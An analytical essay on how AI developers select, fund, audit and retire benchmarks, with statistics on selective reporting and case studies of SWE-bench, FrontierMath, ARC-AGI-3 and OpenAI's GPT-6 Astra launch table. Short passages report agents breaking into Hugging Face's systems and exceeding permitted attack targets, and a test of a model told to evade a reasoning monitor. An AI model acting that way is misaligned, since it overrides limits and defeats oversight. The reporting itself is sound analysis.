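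But developers also keep saturated tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all six models in OpenAI's Astra table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On ARC-AGI-1, the five models with results score between 97.5% and 98.5%. A strict rule against saturated tests would remove both. OpenAI may have kept them because Astra comes first on GPQA Diamond and ties for first on ARC-AGI-1, and it may also have wanted readers to be able to compare Astra with older models. Saturating a benchmark is also good publicity, even though the benchmark may then not be worth running at the next launch. The post's opening paragraph announces that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3.

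OpenAI's handling of contamination is more consistent with its stated reason. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months and published those scores too: 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. A developer that only wanted impressive numbers would have published only the first results. Still, publishing the lower scores carried little risk for OpenAI, because Astra kept a large lead over Sol and the row has no scores for rivals.

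A developer can also object to a benchmark's quality, as OpenAI did when it retired the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified over unreliable grading. But many benchmarks have quality problems. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including some that developers had used in five recent launches. The agent flagged a major fault, such as a wrong answer key or contradictory instructions, in 25.7% of the tasks. This is a rough estimate because the agent makes mistakes. On one benchmark, it caught 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had found independently. If serious faults are anywhere near that common, a complaint about quality is usually true, so outsiders can learn little from it about why a developer dropped one benchmark and kept another.

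Relevance is harder still to test, because it depends on which users the developer has in mind. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 highlighted coding, cybersecurity and biology, which may mean little to people who use a model for everyday chores. A company that sells mainly to programmers could sincerely disagree. OpenAI's table also has rows for "internal" design, data science and database tasks. These may closely resemble its customers' work, but nobody outside OpenAI can look at the tasks to check.

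### What eleven developers highlighted in 2025

In the most complete survey of launch posts so far, Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese companies. The posts contained 231 different benchmarks, though 27 of the releases highlighted none.

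Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, the competition maths test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A reader comparing two announcements may therefore find only a few benchmarks in both.

These figures make the posts look less comparable than they are, because a benchmark that appeared once counts as much as AIME 2025. At least one of the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. Some of the variety is also to be expected, because the releases included models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and a speech model doesn't need a coding score. But the long list of rarely used tests gives developers plenty to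 choose from.

Developers also disagreed about what the same benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. Some companies also changed their own labels. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba at various times put it under instructions, "post-training" and "text". If the stated reason for using a test changes from launch to launch while the test stays the same, that reason probably did not determine the choice. However, writing a program does take reasoning, and some of these labels may just be careless table headings.

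Published criticism seems to have had little effect on which benchmarks developers used. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of HLE's mentions in launch posts came after that report. Baack and colleagues conclude that doubts about a benchmark's accuracy do not stop developers from adopting it.

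The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. If developers had mentioned HLE at a steady rate throughout 2025, nearly half of the mentions would have come after July. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of HLE, so if FutureHouse's error rate held for all of those questions, it would affect about 5% of the test. A developer could have known about the critique and reasonably kept using HLE. The count does show that developers did not generally stop mentioning HLE, so "we choose accurate benchmarks" would be a doubtful reason for using it without further explanation.

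Developers created or helped create 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then tested their own models on them. More than half of those 36 came out in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created. Such a benchmark may suit its creator's model because the company designed it to, or because the company built both around the abilities it cares about most.

None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, bias or harm. Baack and colleagues found no test of resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and none of how a model portrays race or gender. Developers usually put such results in a model card or system card, a longer technical document that fewer people read. The survey left those documents out, so it does not show that developers skipped safety tests. Poor quality may be one reason why developers left safety benchmarks out of their announcements, since the audit by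 Wang and colleagues found major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any field. But quality alone is not a convincing explanation, because developers kept quoting HLE after criticism of its answers. They may have thought that safety scores would not attract customers.

Baack and colleagues call launch benchmarks "flexible narrative devices" and consider them marketing tools as much as scientific ones. They had no access to internal records and interviewed nobody, so their data show what developers published but not why. For example, the creators of GPQA Diamond wrote its questions for experiments on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Baack and colleagues suggest that a developer that highlights a high score on it is hinting that its model has become too capable for people to oversee. It's at least as likely that developers wanted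 a hard science test with clear answers.

The survey has other limits. It covers public posts from a single year, so it cannot show long-term trends. Only one person assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the co-authors reviewed the assignments and discussed doubtful cases. The paper discloses that one of its three authors used to work for Google DeepMind.

### How large a lead selection can produce

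Suppose a developer tests its own model and an equally good one on 20 benchmarks. On each benchmark, chance produces a difference between their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other benchmarks. The developer then publishes only the five on which its own model does best against the other.

In 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, the five highest values average about 1.21. Multiplied by 5 points, that gives an expected lead of about 6 points for a model that is no better than its rival. The developer will almost always have five wins to publish. It leads on each benchmark with probability one half, so the chance that it leads on four or fewer is

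(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6%,

and the chance that it leads on at least five is 99.4%.

If the developer had named the five benchmarks before testing, its expected lead would have been zero, and it would have led by 6 points or more in only about one in 300 launches. The same five scores are strong evidence of a better model if the developer chose its benchmarks in advance, but almost none if it chose them afterwards, and a reader can't tell from the scores which it did.

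The figures below show how the result depends on the assumptions. In the second row, half of the variance is common to all 20 benchmarks, as might happen if a formatting quirk lowered one model's score on every benchmark.

| Assumption | Expected lead on the best five | Chance of leading on at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Equal models, independent noise | 6.1 points | 99.4% |
| Equal models, half of the variance shared | 4.3 points | 76% |
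| Developer's model 3 points worse, independent noise | 3.1 points | 68% |

Selecting benchmarks can thus make a slightly worse model look better, but it can't do much for one that is far behind. It is also harder to make a model look best against more rivals. If a developer compares its model with four equally good ones, the model has a one-in-five chance of coming first on each benchmark, and its chance of coming first on at least five falls to 37%. Developers therefore have a motive to compare their models with as few rivals as they can.

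Noise of 5 points is plausible for small tests. On a test of 100 independent questions, the score of a model that answers 80% correctly on average has a standard deviation of 4 points from chance alone, and the difference between two such models' scores has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran just over 100 short tests on a range of models every day in the second half of August 2026. Scores changed enough from day to day that the top three models frequently swapped places. Chance affects scores less on larger benchmarks, but a model's performance also varies between benchmarks for other reasons, and a developer can exploit that variation in the same way.

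In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) used real results to show how the choice of datasets can change which forecasting method looks best. They compared 13 methods of predicting a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, on what they describe as 13 datasets, though their table lists 14. For each method, they searched for the combinations of datasets on which it ranked highest. With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, they could make 46% of the methods (six of the 13) look like the best and put 77% (ten) in the top three. With three datasets, those shares rose to 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three.

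Erratic methods benefited most. Two neural-network methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset. Either could look like the best method on five well-chosen datasets, and TCN could on six. These percentages show what is possible for someone who runs every test and searches every combination, not how many researchers do that. Roque and colleagues also use "cherry-picking" for random choices of too few datasets, so their use of the term doesn't imply a motive.

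*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of such datasets, contains a more extreme demonstration. It introduces a deliberately silly method of comparing two series that discards the first quarter of each and measures the distance between the rest. This method clearly beat the standard one on 20 datasets picked for the purpose, but not on the whole collection. The paper adds that when a study reports results on only part of the archive, an outsider has essentially no way of knowing whether the researchers chose that part before or after they saw the results.

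### What a missing score should tell a reader

Selective reporting would not matter if readers drew the right conclusion from missing scores. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that people should treat undisclosed information as bad news.

Suppose a developer has run a test on which it could have scored 20, 40, 60 or 80, all equally likely. It may publish the score or keep quiet, but it cannot lie, and its customers know that it ran the test. If every developer kept quiet, customers would expect a score of 50, so a developer with 60 or 80 would do better to publish. Customers would then realize that a silent developer must have 20 or 40, and would expect 30, so a developer with 40 would do better to publish too. Only a developer with 20 would have no reason to publish, and customers could infer its score from its silence. On this argument, competition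 and skeptical customers are enough to make developers disclose their scores, without a law or an auditor.

It breaks down when customers don't know who ran the test. Suppose that half of all developers never ran it and would have averaged 50 if they had. The silent group now includes all of these developers, plus those that ran the test and scored 20 or 40, who make up another quarter of the total. The expected score of a silent developer is

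(0.50 × 50 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 ≈ 43.

A developer that scored 40 now looks better if it doesn't report the score, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it apart from developers that never ran the test. Even rational customers can therefore overestimate it.

Readers of a launch post usually cannot tell why a score is missing. The developer may not have run the test, may have run it and withheld the result, may have left it out for strategic reasons, or may have considered it irrelevant to the model. Agarwal and Jain list these possibilities and say that the public record does not allow anyone to distinguish them. In their own study of India's progress in AI, they found standardized results in the fields they surveyed for only three of 12 government-supported organizations, and they warn that the lack of results from the other nine does not prove that their models are weak. Developers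 highlighted 231 benchmarks in 2025, so any one post omits nearly all of them, and most of these omissions are not significant.

Some gaps are more informative. Chan noticed that OpenAI's 2024 post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and he wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four. These tests were well known, and Anthropic, OpenAI's nearest rival, had just published its scores on them, so OpenAI almost certainly knew about them and could easily have run them. That brings the case close to the one Grossman and Milgrom describe, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o did worse.

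Outsiders can sometimes supply the results a developer leaves out. Once a model is on sale, anyone can run it on a public benchmark, so a developer that expects this has less to gain from omitting a poor result. Developers have no such incentive to disclose results on internal tests, which nobody else can run.

### A test for strategic reporting

If developers published mainly the benchmarks that flattered them, models should look better on the benchmarks that developers report than on the ones they ignore. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, tested this with two colleagues from Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first built a common scale for models that had taken different tests. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

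score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

For the test, the researchers compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had reported a score with ten on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the ones developers ignored tended to be newer and harder. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, then repeated the comparison using different benchmarks to set the zero point of the scale.

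Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year of progress, although at the paper's main estimate of 0.55 units a year it would be a little over a fifth. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they divided the benchmarks at random many times. A gap at least as large appeared in 22% of the divisions on average, and in 10% to 37% depending on which benchmark fixed the scale. The gap is therefore not statistically significant by the usual standards, and they conclude that their results offer no significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically.

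This is evidence against the view that published scores are mostly hype. If models did very well on advertised tests and poorly on everything else, it would probably have shown up even with only 19 benchmarks. The single capability number also predicts most scores fairly well, so a model that is strong on one test tends to be strong on most others. Language-model developers therefore have less room for selection than forecasters do.

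With so few benchmarks, the test could still have missed a smaller effect, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. The observed difference was also in the direction that strategic reporting would produce. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a bias of 0.12 in favor of one developer could change which developer leads.

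The study also could not detect the kind of selection that matters most at a launch, which is a developer picking the tests on which it beats the others. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as reported if any of the eight developers had ever published a score on it. If Google left out a coding test on which it trailed and Anthropic published its own score, the test would count as reported for both companies, and the analysis would miss Google's omission. The study is therefore evidence about whether the industry as a whole favors benchmarks that exaggerate progress, but much weaker evidence about how each developer chooses its tests.

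Google DeepMind paid for the work and is one of the eight developers, so it had an interest in the findings. But the paper describes the procedure in enough detail for others to check it, lists the benchmarks in each group, and comes with public code.

The same analysis supports an innocent explanation for why companies' benchmark tables make their own models look good. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted and worse on a geography test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google more for images. If each company also picks benchmarks that test the abilities it trains for, its model will look good in the table even if nobody checked the scores first.

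### The GPT-6 Astra table

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published results that it had a reason to leave out. Astra scored 57.2% on HLE with tools, behind three Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%), Claude Fable 5 (63.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (63.6%). OpenAI printed all four scores in the same row.

The table has 40 rows, and 27 of them include at least one model from another company. Astra leads in 21 of the 27, ties in one and trails in five, so the developer did not print only its wins. Besides HLE, Astra trails on two combined indices from the testing company Artificial Analysis and, by less than half a point, on two versions of FrontierCode.

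OpenAI may still have considered the results when it chose the rows. The post does not disclose how many other tests OpenAI ran, so it could have reported five losses out of 27 and left out many more. Some of the losses would also have been hard to hide, because Artificial Analysis publishes its own leaderboards and HLE scores for the Claude models were already public. OpenAI could expect readers to notice if it skipped them. Grossman and Milgrom would predict that even a purely self-interested company would disclose its results under those conditions. The HLE row is still evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, but weaker evidence than a damaging score from a private test would be.

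OpenAI reports the losses only in the tables at the end of the announcement. In the first paragraph, it calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cites scores of 98% or more on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. The tables show that all three Claude models beat Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with Fable 5.1 ahead by 65.7 to 61.2. OpenAI also describes Astra as the best model for software engineering to date, though Claude Opus 5 scores slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

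Many comparisons are missing. Thirteen rows contain only OpenAI's own models, Meta does not appear, and Google's only entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has scores in eight rows. Some blanks probably have practical causes, such as the cost of running a rival's model or the lack of a published score. But a missing score can't show a rival beating OpenAI, and the 13 rows with only OpenAI's models include all the results on long documents and most of those on alignment.

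The six alignment rows are a change from the posts of 2025, in which Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmark. OpenAI built at least some of the tests itself, and only one row has scores for another company's models. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI created a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI had an obvious practical reason to want such a test after the incident, but it also had a reputation to repair, and the result was excellent publicity.

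Yet the post also reports an unfavorable safety result. OpenAI tested how easily a monitor can follow a model's written reasoning when the model is told to evade the monitor, and found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this themselves, so OpenAI faced much less of the pressure that might explain the HLE row. It reported the finding in the post's text but not in its tables.

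## Benchmarks that developers pay for, write or retire

AI developers wrote some of the benchmarks in their launch posts themselves. A developer that writes or pays for a benchmark can decide which questions count as fair and who may see the answers, and a large developer can persuade others to stop using a benchmark. OpenAI has done all of this with the coding benchmark SWE-bench and the maths benchmark FrontierMath. In 2026 it also disputed how the nonprofit ARC Prize ran its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3.

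### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each problem is an issue that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to correct the code. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the original understated models' abilities because some of its tests rejected correct solutions. In one problem, a user had reported that a setting had no effect. To pass, a model had to produce a warning in the exact words that programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems, with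 three developers checking each one. A serious objection from any one of them removed the problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the change, because GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on Verified. Anticipating the objection that it had simply made the test easier, OpenAI sorted the problems by how long a programmer would need to solve them and found that scores had also risen among problems of similar difficulty. This supports the stated reason but doesn't prove it, because a reviewer may call a problem unclear when it is only hard. OpenAI conceded that its filter probably removed too many problems.

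OpenAI also had a reason to want low scores, because it used SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and a higher score was evidence of greater risk. The announcement reports SWE-bench Verified results only for GPT-4o, so OpenAI was not using it to advertise a lead over a rival.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that this slowdown made the company ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned,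 so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

These faults affect about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's private reasoning included a detail from the release notes of the software it was supposed to fix. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

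In July 2026 OpenAI retracted that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

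The best score on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score no more than 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, because some have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. Others leave out a requirement, which the model may have guessed or remembered.

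### Was OpenAI dropping tests it was losing?

OpenAI was slightly behind when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, as would be expected if it chose benchmarks by its ranking, but the deficit was so small that it had little to gain from hiding it. Steel.dev's table of developers' own figures lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, which matches the record OpenAI cited. The 0.9-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is only four or five problems out of 500, and a score near 80% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

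OpenAI warned in August 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen these problems, yet it used the benchmark well into 2025, so the likelihood of contamination was evidently not enough to make it stop. It had also been reporting scores on Pro for months before it published its case against Verified, so the publication dates do not establish that the audit led to the switch.

OpenAI also applied its criteria unevenly at first. Before recommending Pro, it checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. But its February announcement describes no audit of Pro's tests, which were likely to have similar faults because Pro also takes its tasks from past changes to real software. OpenAI seems to have recommended Pro too soon. That looks more like haste than a pretext for leaving Verified, because OpenAI later checked Pro and announced that it was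 broken, which a pretext would not have required.

Whether the retraction hurt or helped OpenAI depends on whether it was leading on Pro, and OpenAI does not name the model that scored 80.3%. In the same month, it released its GPT-5.6 models for general use, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results in coding for Sol, the largest of them. OpenAI lost a result it could have advertised if Sol led on Pro, but avoided an unfavorable comparison if Sol trailed.

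On balance, the faults explain OpenAI's decisions better than its ranking does. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, labels Verified "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI also published evidence that counted against its own model. If the 31 suspicious solutions came from the run behind GPT-5.2's published score, they account for about 6 of its 80 points. OpenAI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra include neither version of SWE-bench, so the company has not gone back to a test it rejected.

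However, the faults were there from the start, so they do not explain why OpenAI acted when it did. Both times, it published its audit after the best scores had reached about 80%, when a benchmark has little room left to measure progress. Saturation was therefore probably an actual reason for the timing, and OpenAI more or less acknowledged this in February when it said that slowing progress had prompted its question.

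The difference between a model's scores on Verified and Pro doesn't measure how much it had memorized, because Pro's tasks are also longer and harder. Some commentators have read it that way anyway. Clauday, for example, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified but only 45.9% on Pro, and concludes that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage.

### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

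In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding became public only with that announcement.

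Epoch AI later published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. OpenAI would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

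Epoch said it worked with OpenAI because of cost. It had approached several potential funders, and OpenAI offered both money and technical expertise. This is believable because problems that take experts a long time to write are expensive.

The contract is a less convincing explanation for Epoch's silence. It required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only before the o3 launch. But by Epoch's own account, the agreement did not prevent it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and many of them did not know. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that most contributors had the impression that the questions would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark. Epoch admitted that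 it should have told them more.

Epoch does not explain why OpenAI took so long to give permission. OpenAI might have wanted the benchmark to look independent, or it might have been keeping its research plans secret until launch. The date of the permission counts somewhat against the first explanation, because looking independent would have been most valuable when OpenAI announced a record. However, neither organization disclosed at that point that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, which mattered more for interpreting the score.

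A developer that has the answers can train a model on them or, less obviously, use them to test several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. The LessWrong post reports second-hand information that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which would include the second use. Its author knew of no agreement that ruled out training on the problems, and Epoch's clarification does not mention one. None of this is evidence that OpenAI did train on them.

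The 50 problems with secret solutions allow only a rough check. If a model with no unfair advantage scored about 25% on the other 250 problems, the difference between its scores on the two sets would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. A model's score on the 50 problems would have to be about 13 points lower before anyone could be confident that seeing the other answers had helped. OpenAI also has the text of those 50 problems, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them.

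Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. It also lists its larger donations, including a $70,000 grant in March 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath.

In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark after errors were found in 42% of the problems. Secrecy keeps questions out of training data, but it may also have helped the errors go unnoticed, because few outsiders could read a problem and see that the answer was wrong. OpenAI, a sponsor, could read nearly all the problems, but its access and expertise were not enough to keep the benchmark accurate. Epoch published the correction almost three months before OpenAI announced Astra's results, so Epoch probably did not design the correction around those results.

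### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. It scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize originally ran every model with the same simple harness. According to The Decoder, it wanted the benchmark to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system around it. ARC Prize had some evidence for this concern. With a harness people had designed for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

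In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness was partly responsible for Sol's low score. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the game's history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

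ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet took the criticism well. The Decoder quotes him as saying that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept the practice if everyone clearly reported the settings and costs.

When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

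| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness also changed how much reasoning effort affected Astra's score. With the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, and Astra did far better at the lowest setting than it did with the Standard harness at the highest. OpenAI's account of Sol's difficulties suggests why. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to reason at length each time to recover its understanding of the game. If it keeps its reasoning, it can work out the rules once and then apply them. The two harnesses therefore use the same games to test different things.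 The Standard harness tests how well a model can manage with only its own notes, and the Provider Adapter tests whether it can learn a game with its memory intact.

ARC Prize put both scores in the first line of its summary. It defended the Standard harness as a fair comparison between companies, and said that a future AI with general, human-like ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It accepted that the Provider Adapter measures something separate, which is how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It plans to publish both results from now on. This fits its original reason reasonably well, because the two settings contain no strategy for any particular game and so do not bring back the kind of human help that ARC Prize had wanted to keep out.

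OpenAI put 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch post and left out the 62.7%. It said its settings better match real-world performance, which is consistent with what it had argued five weeks earlier. OpenAI did not invent that argument to explain Astra's scores, because they had not yet been published. But it had looked into the harness only after its models got scores it found puzzlingly low, and it might never have noticed the deleted reasoning if Sol had come first.

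In July OpenAI had recommended that people who compare models use tests with its preferred settings, but it did not follow this consistently in its own table. The table lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, which both come from the Standard harness. To follow the recommendation, OpenAI needed new scores for the other two models, or at least a note that Sol had reached 38.3% on the public games with the same settings. A footnote explains how OpenAI ran Astra but does not mention that the others ran differently.

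Some readers drew the wrong conclusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without explaining the difference. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI chose the unfair comparison because it was more impressive, even though the fair one was impressive too.

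Opus 5 might also have scored much higher with another harness. The software project Strands Agents claims that the model scored 99.95% and completed every level with the project's own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, not a result from ARC Prize's official tests, so the score cannot be ranked directly against Astra's. If the claim is true, however, both models can score nearly 100% with a suitable harness, and ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show which is better. With the Standard harness, Astra scores about twice as high as Opus 5.

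ARC Prize has interests of its own, since it accepts donations from AI companies and needs them to care about its benchmark. Under its testing policy, it discloses its donors, gives them no say over methods, and has three outside academics review its approach. The policy also caps spending on a single run at $10,000. All 12 Astra runs cost more than that, from $17,332 to $49,791, and ARC Prize does not explain the exception in its post about the results. The extra spending applied to both harnesses, so it does not account for the gap between them. But a smaller developer whose model hits the cap could fairly ask why Astra's runs were allowed to exceed it.

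### The case for benchmarks made by developers

Good benchmarks are expensive to make, and developers can pay for them. OpenAI had three people review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and later had five engineers review each suspicious task in SWE-bench Pro. Few university groups could afford that much review. OpenAI also released its reviewers' judgments on the 1,699 problems, which other researchers could use or dispute.

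A developer has information about its models that outsiders lack. OpenAI noticed contamination in GPT-5.2 partly because it could read the model's private reasoning. It could also identify a handicap in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it knew how its models handle long conversations in its own products.

Developers can also commission realistic tasks and keep them secret. OpenAI recommends this and cites its benchmark GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Such tasks are less likely to leak into training data than problems from public software projects.

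Outsiders have to take the results of a secret test on trust, however, and the Astra launch showed how little information they may get. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. On an internal test of hallucination, meaning false statements by the model, the post listed Astra's error rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, within about a day. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the technical document for Astra did not give the number of questions in that test. Without this number, outsiders cannot judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is large or just noise.

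Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath's hardest problems also changed, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. A later version of the post lists Fable at 87.8% again. These percentages all fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, so the drop of nearly ten points was probably a difference of four problems.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Not all the changes favored Astra. Two Claude models gained on a health benchmark, and Sol's score on OpenAI's new cybersecurity test rose for a time from 5.5% to 11.5%, which narrowed Astra's lead. OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. A draft of the post that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's result at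 maximum effort. The published post gave 99.9%, which is ARC Prize's result at high effort. OpenAI probably changed the figure because its stated rule is to report the best score at any effort level.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. He would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score. This would take OpenAI very little effort and would let readers tell whether the company was correcting a score or searching for a better one.

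A developer could make its own benchmark convincing in several other ways. It could ask an outside organization to keep a set of questions that the developer never sees, a stricter arrangement than FrontierMath's, and to publish every result. It could disclose who paid for the benchmark and who has the answers before anyone contributes a question. It could also run rivals' models with the settings their makers recommend, as OpenAI wanted ARC Prize to do for Sol.

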